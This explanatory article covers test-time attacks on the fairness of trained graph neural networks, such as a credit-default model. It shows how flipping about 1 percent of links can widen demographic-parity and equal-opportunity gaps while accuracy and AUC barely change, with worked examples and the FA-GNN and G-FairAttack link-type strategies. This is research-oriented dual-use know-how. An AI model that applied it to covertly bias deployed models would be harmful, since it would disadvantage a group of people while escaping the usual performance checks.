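# Test-time attacks that change the fairness of trained graph neural networks while accuracy stays nearly the same

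## Graph neural networks, fairness gaps and attacks at inference

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about each member of a network by combining that member's attributes with those of the members it is linked to. Researchers have applied GNNs to fraud detection, recommendation and credit risk, where the members are often people or their accounts. In these applications, a GNN can favour one demographic group over another, and how strongly it does so depends partly on the links. An attacker can widen the gap between groups after training by changing a small share of the links, chosen so that overall accuracy stays nearly the same.

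Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, built the Credit defaulter graph to test predictions of which credit card customers will fail to pay. It has 30,000 people, with links between those whose spending and payment patterns are similar. The sensitive attribute, which divides people into the groups under comparison, is usually age. After a card issuer trains a GNN on this graph and puts it into service, an intruder in the database could add or remove 2,000 links. That is about 1 percent of the 200,526 links in the version that Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, used to test G-FairAttack, their method for choosing which links to change. The model and the customers' attributes would stay the same, but scores near the changed links would differ. If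 the intruder has chosen well, most of the difference would fall on one age group.

### From links to predictions

In the credit graph, people are nodes and the links between them are edges. Node classification is the task of predicting a label for every node (here, default or no default) when only some nodes have known labels to train on. The input is two matrices. The attribute matrix $X$ has one row per node, with 13 numbers per person in the credit graph. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and a 0 otherwise. For 30,000 people, $A$ covers about 450 million possible pairs, nearly all of them 0. An edge flip adds a missing edge or removes an existing one, which changes only the entry for that pair. A trained GNN is a function $f_\theta(A, X)$ that returns a score for every node. The model's parameters,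 $\theta$, are the numbers learned in training.

GNNs compute these scores by message passing. Each node starts with a vector of its own attributes. In every layer of the network, the node collects the current vectors of its neighbours, merges them into one, and combines the result with its own vector. Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, write the step for node $i$ in layer $k$ as

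$$a_i^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_j^{(k-1)} : j \in N(i)\}\big), \qquad h_i^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\big(h_i^{(k-1)}, a_i^{(k)}\big)$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$ and $h_i$ is its vector. After two layers, a common depth, a customer's vector depends on everyone within two links. The three designs that matter most for fairness attacks differ mainly in how much weight each neighbour gets.

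The graph convolutional network (GCN) uses weights that depend only on how many links each node has. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, first give every node a link to itself, so that its own attributes stay in the mix, and then apply the rule

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\big)$$

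Here $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix with the self-links, $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix of link counts, $H^{(l)}$ stacks the vectors of all nodes at layer $l$, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trainable parameters, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0. For a single node $i$, the rule takes a weighted sum in which neighbour $j$'s vector has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's number of links plus one. A customer with three links has $\tilde d = 4$ and gives weight 1/4 to their own vector. A neighbour with eight links has $\tilde d = 9$ and gets weight $1/\sqrt{36}$, or 1/6. A new link therefore brings in a new neighbour's attributes and lowers the weight of everything the node was already averaging.

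Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, designed GraphSAGE for graphs that keep gaining nodes. In its simplest version the neighbours' vectors go into a plain average:

$$h_{N(i)}^{k} = \text{mean}\{h_j^{k-1} : j \in N(i)\}, \qquad h_i^{k} = \sigma\big(W^{k}\,[\,h_i^{k-1} \,\|\, h_{N(i)}^{k}\,]\big)$$

Here $\|$ denotes concatenation, so GraphSAGE applies separate weights to a node's own attributes and to those of its neighbourhood, whereas GCN applies the same weights to both. GraphSAGE then rescales each vector to length 1. It uses a random sample of neighbours instead of all of them to keep the amount of computation predictable. Hamilton and colleagues used sample sizes of 25 and 10 for the two layers.

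The graph attention network (GAT), from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, computes the weight of each neighbour from the attributes of the two nodes at the ends of the link. The first step gives every link a raw score,

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{T}[\,W h_i \,\|\, W h_j\,]\big)$$

in which $W$ and $a$ are trainable and LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 and leaves positive ones alone. A softmax then turns the raw scores around node $i$ into positive weights that add up to 1, and the node's new vector is the weighted sum:

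$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big)$$

For GAT, $N(i)$ includes node $i$ itself. If a node's neighbourhood has three entries with raw scores 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights sum to 1, adding a link reduces the weights of all the others, and the reduction is large if the new link has a high raw score. In practice, a GAT layer runs several of these attention calculations in parallel, each with its own parameters, and concatenates or averages the results.

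In all three designs, a last step turns each node's final vector into a score between 0 and 1, and the model predicts the positive class when the score is at least 0.5. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average cross-entropy loss over the labelled nodes. For one node with true label $y$ and score $p$, the loss is $-[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$. A wrong score near 0 or 1 adds far more to the loss than a wrong score near 0.5. The parameters stay fixed after training.

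### Four measures of a classifier

Two of the measures concern predictive quality. Accuracy is the share of nodes whose predicted label $\hat y$ equals the true label $y$. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a random positive node has a higher score than a random negative one. With $n_+$ positive nodes, $n_-$ negative nodes and scores $p$, and ignoring ties,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i], \qquad \text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0} \mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j]$$

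where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so the threshold of 0.5 plays no part in it.

The other two compare groups. Let $s$ be the sensitive attribute, with values 0 and 1. The demographic parity gap (ΔDP) is the difference between the groups in the share of nodes with a positive prediction. The equal opportunity gap (ΔEO) is the same difference among truly positive nodes only:

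$$\Delta\text{DP} = |\text{PR}_0 - \text{PR}_1|$$

$$\Delta\text{EO} = |\text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1|$$

Here $\text{PR}_s$, the positive rate of group $s$, is the share of its nodes with $\hat y = 1$. The true positive rate, $\text{TPR}_s$, is the same share among only those of its nodes with $y = 1$.

Dai and Wang, like many others, write ΔDP as ΔSP, for statistical parity. *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still uses the same two definitions. A value of 0 means no gap. Both metrics are absolute differences, so neither shows which group is ahead.

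An invented example with ten customers shows all four. Positive here means that the customer will repay.

| Customer | Group | Truly repays | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | older | yes | 0.92 | repay |
| 2 | older | yes | 0.81 | repay |
| 3 | older | yes | 0.74 | repay |
| 4 | older | no | 0.63 | repay |
| 5 | older | no | 0.22 | default |
| 6 | younger | yes | 0.88 | repay |
| 7 | younger | yes | 0.67 | repay |
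| 8 | younger | yes | 0.41 | default |
| 9 | younger | no | 0.35 | default |
| 10 | younger | no | 0.14 | default |

The predictions for customers 4 and 8 are wrong, so accuracy is 8/10, or 80 percent. For AUC, the six customers who repay and the four who do not form 24 pairs. The customer who repays has the higher score in every pair except that of customers 4 and 8, so AUC is 23/24, about 0.96. The formulas for accuracy and AUC do not use the group $s$. Four of the five older customers and two of the five younger ones have a positive prediction, so ΔDP is |0.8 − 0.4| = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. Among customers who truly repay, all three older ones and two of the three younger ones have a positive prediction, so ΔEO is 1/3, about 33 points.

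Gaps on real graphs are usually smaller, but the links often widen them. Dai and Wang trained several models to predict the working field of users of Pokec, a Slovak social network, with region as the sensitive attribute. On their Pokec-z sample, a plain neural network that used only the users' attributes reached 65.3 percent accuracy with a ΔDP of 3.8 points. A GCN, which also used the friendships, reached 70.2 percent with a ΔDP of 9.9, and a GAT reached 70.4 percent with 9.1. Of the 882,765 friendships in that graph, 95 percent join users from the same region, so averaging over neighbours makes users from one region look more alike and the two regions look more different. The pattern was less clear on a small graph of 403 basketball players, where the GCN's ΔDP was less than two points higher than the plain network's and the spread between runs was almost as large as that difference.

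In *EDITS*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021) used artificial data to isolate the role of links. They drew attributes for 500 men and 500 women from the same distribution, then linked men with high values into one dense community and women with low values into another. After a GCN-style averaging step, the two groups' attributes had visibly different distributions. In the reverse case, where attributes differed sharply by gender and links were placed at random, averaging shrank the difference. Links alone can therefore create or reduce a gap between groups without any change to people's own attributes.

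### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, which changes the model's parameters. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the graph that the trained model takes as input. Zhang and colleagues cover both with one formula, in which the attacker edits the clean adjacency matrix $A$ into $A'$ to maximize the bias in the predictions $f_\theta(A', X)$. The parameters $\theta$ come from training on $A$ under evasion and on $A'$ under poisoning.

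Poisoning and evasion are easy to confuse when reading results, because harmless changes to a training graph also move fairness gaps. Lu and colleagues collected a graph of more than 30,000 GitHub developers and added 4 percent more links at random. The ΔDP of a GCN fell from 12.5 to 11.0 points, and its AUC fell from 85.4 to 84.3 percent. They trained the GCN on the enlarged graph, so the result is not evidence about evasion.

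Evasion is possible because the parameters in the update rules are separate from the links, so a new adjacency matrix can produce new scores with the same $W$ and $a$. The GraphSAGE and GAT teams counted this as a strength. Both tested their models on protein graphs that were not used in training, and Hamilton and colleagues had in mind production systems whose graphs change all the time. A bank's graph also changes as customers join, leave and change their habits, and each round of scoring has to use the current links. An attacker can therefore act at any time after deployment, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, makes defence harder and more expensive. Comparing the model file with a backup copy would not reveal the attack, because only the links have changed, but restoring the old links would restore the old predictions.

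How an attacker could change the links depends on the graph. On a social network, Zhang and colleagues suggest, an attacker could hijack inactive accounts and change their connections. Links in the credit graph are calculated from payment records, so customers cannot add them directly. An attacker would need access to the stored data, and Zhang and colleagues name weak database access control as one way to get it. Their experiments edit the adjacency matrix directly, so they measure how much damage a given set of edits does, but not how hard those edits would be to make.

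Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the victim model's architecture and parameters, and can compute exactly what any edge flip would do. A gray-box attacker, in the sense Zhang and colleagues use, knows the attributes, the links, the true labels and every node's sensitive attribute, but not the model. This attacker trains a substitute model, called a surrogate, finds edits that work on it, and hopes they also work on the victim. A black-box attacker in this scheme lacks the true labels as well, though elsewhere in computer security "black-box" often means that the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Zhang and colleagues consider black-box fairness attacks very difficult because group fairness measures rely on true labels. This is true of ΔEO, but ΔDP needs only predictions and group membership. For an attack on ΔDP, the missing labels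 matter mainly because the attacker has nothing to train the surrogate on. Zhang and colleagues suggest training a model on similar data from another source and using its predictions in place of the true labels.

Even the gray-box setting assumes the attacker knows sensitive attributes that a real attacker might not. A bank has its customers' ages on record, but an outsider might not know them, and on social networks sensitive attributes are often missing. Dai and Wang cite a finding that only 14 percent of teenage Facebook users made their complete profiles public.

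### Three fairness-aware designs

Much of the research tests attacks on fairness-aware GNNs, which are designed to have small fairness gaps. Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, sort these methods by whether they act on the data before training, on the training itself, or on the model's output afterwards. Attack studies repeatedly target the same three designs.

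The simplest method trains the model to minimise cross-entropy plus $\alpha$ times ΔDP, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the fairness penalty. Small changes in the parameters usually don't change the number of positive predictions, so a penalty computed from yes-or-no predictions usually has zero gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the penalty from the scores instead.

FairGNN, by Dai and Wang, trains a GNN classifier against an adversary network, which is trained to predict each node's sensitive attribute from the classifier's internal vectors. The classifier's loss falls when the adversary fails, and another term pushes the covariance between predictions and the sensitive attribute towards zero. A third network estimates the sensitive attribute where it is unknown, as it was for all but 200 of the 67,797 users in Pokec-z. With a GCN as the classifier, FairGNN cut ΔDP on that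 graph from 9.9 to 0.9 points, while accuracy fell from 70.2 to 70.0 percent.

EDITS, by Dong and colleagues, reduces bias in the graph before any GNN trains on it and leaves the model unchanged. It rescales attributes and flips edges to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the groups, both before and after message passing. This distance is roughly how far one group's values would have to shift, on average, to match the other's. Attackers also flip edges, but to widen fairness gaps. On a graph of 1,000 clients of a German bank, with gender as the sensitive attribute, a GCN had a ΔDP of 43.1 points on the original data and 2.0 on the modified data, while AUC fell from 74.5 to 71.0 percent.

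## Why a fairness gap can move while accuracy and AUC stay still

Accuracy depends only on how many errors a model makes. A fairness gap also depends on which group each error falls in and whether it is a wrong "yes" or a wrong "no". An attacker can therefore change the gap without changing accuracy by rearranging the errors while keeping the total the same.

### Counting errors by group

Suppose group $s$ has $n_s$ members, and let its base rate $b_s$ be the share who are truly positive. A false positive is a truly negative person with a positive prediction, and a false negative is the reverse. Write $FP_s$ and $FN_s$ for their numbers in group $s$. The positive predictions in a group are its true positives, minus the ones the model misses, plus the ones it wrongly adds, so the group's positive rate is $b_s + (FP_s - FN_s)/n_s$. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives the signed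 parity gap:

$$g_{DP} = (b_0 - b_1) + \frac{FP_0 - FN_0}{n_0} - \frac{FP_1 - FN_1}{n_1}$$

ΔDP is the absolute value of $g_{DP}$. With $n = n_0 + n_1$ people in total, accuracy uses the same four counts:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 1 - \frac{FP_0 + FN_0 + FP_1 + FN_1}{n}$$

All four error counts have the same sign in the formula for accuracy. In the gap, $FP_0$ and $FN_1$ raise the value, while $FN_0$ and $FP_1$ lower it. The gap therefore changes if an error moves to the other group, or if a false positive replaces a false negative in the same group. Doing both at once leaves the gap unchanged if the groups are the same size.

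The ten customers in the earlier example fit this formula. Both age groups had a base rate of 3/5, and the model made one false positive among the older customers and one false negative among the younger ones. The gap was therefore 0 + 1/5 + 1/5, or 40 percentage points. If the model had instead made one false positive in each group, accuracy would still be 80 percent, but the gap would be zero.

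The signed equal opportunity gap is simpler. If group $s$ has $P_s$ truly positive members,

$$g_{EO} = \frac{FN_1}{P_1} - \frac{FN_0}{P_0}$$

and false positives play no part.

### How much room the errors leave

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that a group's positive rate differs from its base rate by at most the group's error rate. The reason is that false positives and false negatives offset each other in the positive rate but add up in the error rate. The signed parity gap therefore lies within the sum of the two groups' error rates of the base-rate difference. For two groups of equal size and an overall error rate $e$, that sum is $2e$:

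$$(b_0 - b_1) - 2e \;\le\; g_{DP} \;\le\; (b_0 - b_1) + 2e$$

The gap reaches the upper end when every error in group 0 is a false positive and every error in group 1 is a false negative. This requires enough truly negative people in group 0 and enough truly positive people in group 1 for those errors to occur. At 90 percent accuracy and equal base rates, ΔDP could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points. A perfect classifier has $e = 0$, so its gap must equal the base-rate difference.

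The fairness gap can move further at the same accuracy when groups differ in size, because each error in a small group changes that group's positive prediction rate more. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the nodes and the overall error rate is 5 percent. If all the errors are in that group, and they are all false positives or all false negatives, the group's positive prediction rate differs from its base rate by 50 percentage points.

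Even when a model has reached parity, its fairness gap can change while accuracy stays the same. Zhao and Gordon prove that if two groups have different base rates, the group error rates of any classifier with no parity gap add up to at least that difference. For example, if two groups of equal size have base rates of 50 and 40 percent, a model with a ΔDP of zero must get at least 5 percent of its predictions wrong. The same number of errors, distributed differently, could produce a gap of 20 points with no change in accuracy.

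In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) map every possible combination of utility and disparity for a fixed population. They measure utility as the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate. The combinations form a dense grid of points inside a polygon, and moving to a neighbouring point means changing one person's label. They wanted to know whether a company accused of discrimination could have found a fairer model that was equally useful, and concluded that it usually could, except at very high accuracy. An attacker searches the same polygon for points with a larger gap. Laufer and colleagues warn that no reasonable model may exist for some of the points. This limits an attacker who can only edit edges even more, because flipping one edge shifts several people's scores at once. A real attack may therefore fall well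 short of the upper bounds given above.

### An example with 1,000 people

Suppose each group has 500 people, 200 of whom are truly positive. The attack turns ten false negatives in group 0 into true positives and ten true positives in group 1 into false negatives.

| | Group 0 before | Group 0 after | Group 1 before | Group 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct positives | 160 | 170 | 160 | 150 |
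| False negatives | 40 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| False positives | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Correct negatives | 270 | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| Positive rate | 38% | 40% | 38% | 36% |
| Share of true positives found | 80% | 85% | 80% | 75% |

The model makes 140 errors before and after, so accuracy stays at 86 percent. The signed parity gap moves by 4 points and the signed equal opportunity gap by 10. The equal opportunity gap moves more because the same 20 people are a larger share of the 400 whose true label is positive than of all 1,000.

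Other rearrangements move only one of the gaps. If ten false positives in group 1 become correct and ten correct negatives in group 0 become false positives, the parity gap again moves by 4 points and the equal opportunity gap stays the same. To move only the equal opportunity gap, an attacker could remove ten false positives and ten false negatives from group 0 and add ten of each to group 1. Each group would keep the same number of positive predictions, so the parity gap would not change, but the equal opportunity gap would move by 10 points. Accuracy stays the same in both cases.

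What an observer sees also depends on where the gap started, because ΔDP and ΔEO drop the sign. The original 20 changes always add 4 points to the signed parity gap, with these results:

| Signed gap before | Signed gap after | Reported ΔDP |
|---|---|---|
| +6 | +10 | rises from 6 to 10 |
| 0 | +4 | rises from 0 to 4 |
| −2 | +2 | stays at 2 |
| −4 | 0 | falls from 4 to 0 |
| −10 | −6 | falls from 10 to 6 |

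In the third row, the disadvantage has moved from one group to the other, but the reported ΔDP is the same. To increase ΔDP, an attacker has to either widen the existing gap or reverse it so that it ends up larger than it was.

### The cheapest predictions to change

The example assumes that the attacker can fix exactly as many errors as they create. Near the decision threshold, this doesn't require knowing which predictions are wrong. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the most accurate possible classifier and calculates the effect of reversing one of its predictions. If a person's true probability of being positive is $p$, the reversal lowers the expected number of correct predictions by $|2p - 1|$. This drop is 0.9 at $p = 0.95$ but only 0.04 at $p = 0.52$, where the reversed prediction is almost as likely to be right as the original.

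Dai and colleagues shrank fairness gaps by first reversing the predictions in each group that narrowed the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Eliminating the parity gap lowered estimated accuracy by less than half a point on the German credit and Heritage Health data, and by slightly more than two points on the Adult income data. Models picked at random from those with similar accuracy had much larger gaps than the ones this search found, so it matters a great deal which predictions are reversed.

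The formula for the expected loss of accuracy does not depend on the direction of the change. In the population of 1,000, suppose an attacker moves 50 people in group 0 from just below the threshold, with $p = 0.48$, to above it, and 50 people in group 1 from just above it, with $p = 0.52$, to below it. The parity gap moves by 20 points. The expected loss is 100 × 0.04, or four correct predictions, which is 0.4 points of accuracy. The attacker sees only the model's scores, so this works to the extent that those scores match the true probabilities. Zhang and colleagues designed G-FairAttack to prioritize links that affect people whose predictions are easy to change.

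### Why AUC barely moves

AUC depends only on how people are ranked, so it changes only when a truly positive person and a truly negative one swap places. A person's score can cross the 0.5 threshold without passing anyone else's, or while passing only those of people with the same true label. The eight customers below are ranked by their scores before an attack that changes only the scores of S and T.

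| Customer | Group | Truly repays | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | older | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Q | younger | yes | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| R | older | no | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| S | younger | yes | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| T | older | yes | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| U | younger | no | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| V | younger | no | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| W | older | no | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Before the attack, the model predicts a positive outcome for two of the four customers in each group, so ΔDP is zero. After the attack, it predicts a positive outcome for three older customers and one younger customer, so ΔDP is 50 points. Accuracy is 75 percent both times because the model misclassifies T before the attack and S after it. S and T both truly repay, so swapping them in the ranking does not affect any of the 16 pairs that AUC compares. R ranks above both of them before and after the attack, which makes two pairs wrong,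 so AUC stays at 14/16, or 0.875. ΔEO is also 50 points both times, but the younger group is ahead before the attack and the older group is ahead after it.

AUC does change if a score moves far. Suppose S falls to 0.10 instead of 0.48. The predictions, accuracy and both gaps are the same as in the last column, but S now ranks below U, V and W, so AUC drops to 11/16, or 0.69. An attacker who wants to avoid this has to move people's scores just across the threshold.

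Even a less precise attack has little effect on AUC in a large population. A truly positive person who passes $q$ truly negative people in the ranking changes AUC by $q$ divided by the number of positive–negative pairs, which is 400 × 600 = 240,000 in the population of 1,000. If each of the 20 people in the attack passes five truly negative people, the ten who rise add 50 correctly ordered pairs and the ten who fall remove 50, so AUC doesn't change. At worst, the ten who fall would drop from above all 600 truly negative people to below them, which would lower AUC by 2.5 points.

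AUC and accuracy are only loosely linked. In *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization*, Cortes and Mohri point out that reordering people on one side of the threshold can change AUC without changing any prediction. They also show that the average AUC over all rankings with given numbers of false positives and false negatives equals one minus the mean of the false positive rate and the false negative rate. This average does not depend on group membership, so moving errors between groups does not change it. Exchanging one type of error for the other can change it slightly when positives and negatives are unequal in number. In the population of 1,000, replacing ten false negatives with ten false positives raises the average AUC from 85.0 to 85.4 percent.

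The same holds when a whole group shifts slightly. Suppose that raw scores, before the model converts them to the range from 0 to 1, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on +1 for truly positive people and on −1 for truly negative ones. Two equally large groups have the same curves, half of each group is truly positive, and the threshold is at zero. Accuracy is then 84.1 percent, AUC is 92.1 percent and ΔDP is zero. Now raise every score in group 0 and lower every score in group 1 by the same amount:

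| Shift in each group | ΔDP | Loss of accuracy | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 points | 0.12 points | 0.10 points |
| 0.5 | 24.2 points | 2.9 points | 2.5 points |

When a shift raises group 0's scores relative to group 1's but keeps the order within each group, only pairs with one person from each group can change order. AUC rises when truly positive people in group 0 overtake truly negative people in group 1 and falls when truly negative people in group 0 overtake truly positive people in group 1, and these effects nearly cancel. A shift five times as large makes the fairness gap five times as large but the losses in accuracy and AUC about 25 times as large, so small attacks are especially hard to see in those metrics.

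This near-cancellation depends on the groups starting out alike. If the shift is already 0.5, adding another 0.1 widens the gap by the same 4.8 points but lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, ten times as much as the first 0.1 did. So in this example, an attack is harder to notice on a model that treats the groups equally than on one that is already biased.

How much ΔDP changes also depends on how many people have scores near the threshold. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes ΔDP as the distance between the two groups' cumulative score curves at the threshold, so differences elsewhere on the curves don't affect it. In one of its examples, one group has six people who all score 0.5, and the other has four people at 0.4 and one at 0.9. Both groups have a mean score of 0.5, but ΔDP is 80 points because everyone in the first group gets a positive prediction and only one person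 in the second does. If the six scores fall by 0.01, all six lose their positive predictions and ΔDP becomes 20 points in the other direction. The order of the scores doesn't change, so AUC stays the same whatever the true labels are. Accuracy also stays the same if three of the six are truly positive.

### Small gaps from near-constant predictions

A model that predicts "positive" for everyone has a positive prediction rate and a true positive rate of 100 percent in both groups, so ΔDP and ΔEO are both zero. Its accuracy equals the share of people who are truly positive, which can be fairly high. A model that predicts "positive" for almost everyone also has a small gap. If only 1 percent of people get a negative prediction and the groups are equally large, ΔDP is at most 2 points, even if all of those people belong to one group.

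In *FairGSE*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in several fairness-aware GNNs on the Credit graph, where 78 percent of the labels are positive. The clearest case was FairSIN, which tries to cancel out information about the sensitive attribute in each node's vector. It had a ΔDP of 0.5 points and an accuracy of 77.9 percent, but its false positive rate was 99.8 percent, meaning it predicted "positive" for nearly every truly negative customer. An ordinary GCN had a ΔDP of 14.6 points, an accuracy of 75.7 percent and a false positive rate of 46 percent. Judged only by ΔDP and accuracy, FairSIN looks better. AUC hardly separates the two models, at 72.0 percent for FairSIN and 74.1 percent for the GCN, because a model can rank people reasonably well while placing nearly all of them above the threshold.

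Sometimes the model also ranks people no better than chance. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) lists FairGNN on the German credit data with 71.2 percent accuracy, a ΔDP of 0.00 and an AUC of 50.00. These values fit a model that gives everyone the same score, but the same row lists a ΔEO of 6.4 points, which a constant prediction cannot produce.

How easily an attacker could create a gap in such a model depends on its scores. If they all lie between 0.50 and 0.55, lowering one group's scores slightly moves many of its members below the threshold, whereas the same change alters no predictions if all the scores are close to 1. ΔDP is zero in both cases before the attack.

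## How a changed link shifts the predictions for one group

When an attacker adds or removes a link, a GNN's scores change for the people at both ends and for others nearby in the graph. The fairness gap changes if more people cross the threshold in one group than in the other, or if people in the two groups cross it in opposite directions.

### One person and one new link

Suppose a customer's score is the plain average of four values: their own and those of three neighbours. The average is 0.52, so the model predicts the positive class. An attacker then adds a link to someone with a value of 0.1. The new score is (4 × 0.52 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.436, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and the prediction becomes negative. In general, if a node averages $k$ values to $m$, a new neighbour with value $v$ changes the average by

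$$\frac{v-m}{k+1}$$

Predictions for people with few links are therefore the easiest to change. If the customer's 0.52 were an average of 19 values, the same new link would still bring it just below 0.5, but with 20 or more it would not. Removing a link can have the same effect. If one of the three original neighbours has a value of 0.7, deleting the link to that neighbour lowers the average to 0.46.

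The three GNN designs give the new neighbour different weights. GraphSAGE handles a node's own attributes separately, so a new link dilutes only the other neighbours' contribution. A GCN gives less weight to a new neighbour with many links, so linking to a popular account has less effect.

In a GAT, attention determines each entry's weight. If the new neighbour gets weight $w$ and the other four entries share the rest in the same proportions as before, the score is $0.52(1-w) + 0.1w$. This falls below 0.5 once $w$ exceeds 0.02/0.42, or about 0.048, which is less than a quarter of the weight in the plain average. If the four original entries have equal raw attention scores, the new neighbour reaches this weight unless its raw score is at least 1.6 lower than theirs. LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers to a fifth of their size, so if the other raw scores are 0, the new neighbour's input to LeakyReLU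 has to be about −8 to produce a score that low.

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a GAT cannot completely remove a new neighbour's influence, but it can come close. If the new neighbour's raw score is 5 below the others, its weight is 0.002 and the customer's score hardly changes. If its raw score is 2 above the others, its weight is 0.65 and the customer's score drops to 0.25. Attention can therefore make an added link much weaker or much stronger than it would be in a plain average.

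### From two people to two groups

The link also changes the score at its other end. Suppose the new neighbour has a value of 0.1 and an average of 0.42 over four values, and the customer has a value of 0.9. Adding the customer's value raises the neighbour's average to 0.516, so one link has changed two predictions in opposite directions. If the customer is in the younger group and the neighbour is in the older one, and each group has 500 people, the signed parity gap moves by 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, in favour of the older group.

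In a model with two layers, the change spreads further. The customer's first-layer value fell by 0.084. If another person's second-layer score is the average of five first-layer values, including the customer's, it falls by about 0.017, enough to take a score of 0.51 below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues show that in a simplified two-layer GCN, which has no nonlinear step and averages neighbours equally, flipping a link changes only the outputs of its two endpoints and their neighbours. In the standard GCN the effect goes one step further, because a person's number of links also affects how much weight they have in their neighbours' values.

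The number of people a flip reaches depends on the graph. The Credit graph has about 13 links per person, so a typical flip reaches a few dozen people. The Facebook graph that Zhang and colleagues used has 53,498 friendships among 1,045 accounts, or about 102 per account. A flip there can reach around 200 accounts, but each score changes very little because a new neighbour is only one of about a hundred.

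When people link mainly within their own group, most of these side effects stay in that group. On Pokec-z, where nearly all friendships are between users from the same region, an edit that lowers one user's score also lowers the scores of others, mostly from that user's region. An attacker can therefore shift a group's positive rate without editing the links of every person whose prediction changes.

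The spread of a group's scores matters as well as their average. In *FairProp*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) derive an upper bound on the parity gap that depends on the distance between the groups' average final vectors and on how the vectors vary within each group. Added links can affect both. For instance, linking everyone in a group to the same few people would make their scores more alike, and many could then cross the threshold together.

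### Four types of link

An attacker could choose which links to add by the class labels and groups of the two people they connect. Hussain, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, call this approach FA-GNN. They sort links into four types: EE, ED, DE and DD. The first letter shows whether the two people have equal (E) or different (D) class labels, and the second shows the same for their groups. The attacker picks one type and adds random links of that type, up to the budget.

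Their explanation starts from the same formula for the signed parity gap as in the previous section, in which false positives in group 0 and false negatives in group 1 raise the gap. They assume that most links in the original graph join people with the same label. A new link between people with different labels then makes errors more likely at both ends, and a new link between people with the same label makes them less likely. For truly positive people in group 1, this gives four cases:

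| Type | New links go to | Expected change in errors | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | truly negative people in group 0 | more false negatives in group 1, more false positives in group 0 | rises |
| DE | truly negative people in group 1 | more false negatives and more false positives in group 1 | could go either way |
| ED | truly positive people in group 0 | fewer false negatives in both groups | could go either way |
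| EE | other truly positive people in group 1 | fewer false negatives in group 1 | falls |

DD and EE links have predictable effects because nothing in the formula offsets them. Whether they raise ΔDP depends on which group had the higher rate of positive predictions before the attack. If it was group 0, the DD links in the table widen the gap and the EE links narrow it. If it was group 1, the attacker can widen the gap by adding EE links among truly positive members of group 1, or DD links between truly positive members of group 0 and truly negative members of group 1.

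Hussain and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs of 4,000 nodes, with 1,000 for each combination of label and group. Node attributes depended on the label but not the group. Any two nodes had a 0.4 percent chance of a link if they shared a label and a 0.16 percent chance if they did not. For each link type, the researchers added between 5 and 30 percent more links, trained a GCN on 20 labelled nodes, and repeated the process 100 times. Adding DD links raised the signed gap, while adding EE links lowered it at a slower rate. The gap varied widely around zero with DE links and stayed close to zero with ED links. The error rates of the linked nodes also changed as predicted.

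The effect of DD peaked and then shrank as the number of added links grew. Given the densities, a node starts with about eight neighbours that share its label and three that do not. At a budget of 30 percent, each node in the two linked sets gains almost seven more neighbours with the other label, so these become the majority. Hussain and colleagues suggest that the unusual neighbourhoods then make the nodes easy to recognize, and the GCN's errors fall again. When they started from graphs in which most links joined nodes with different labels, the effects reversed, with DD lowering the signed gap and EE raising it at small budgets.

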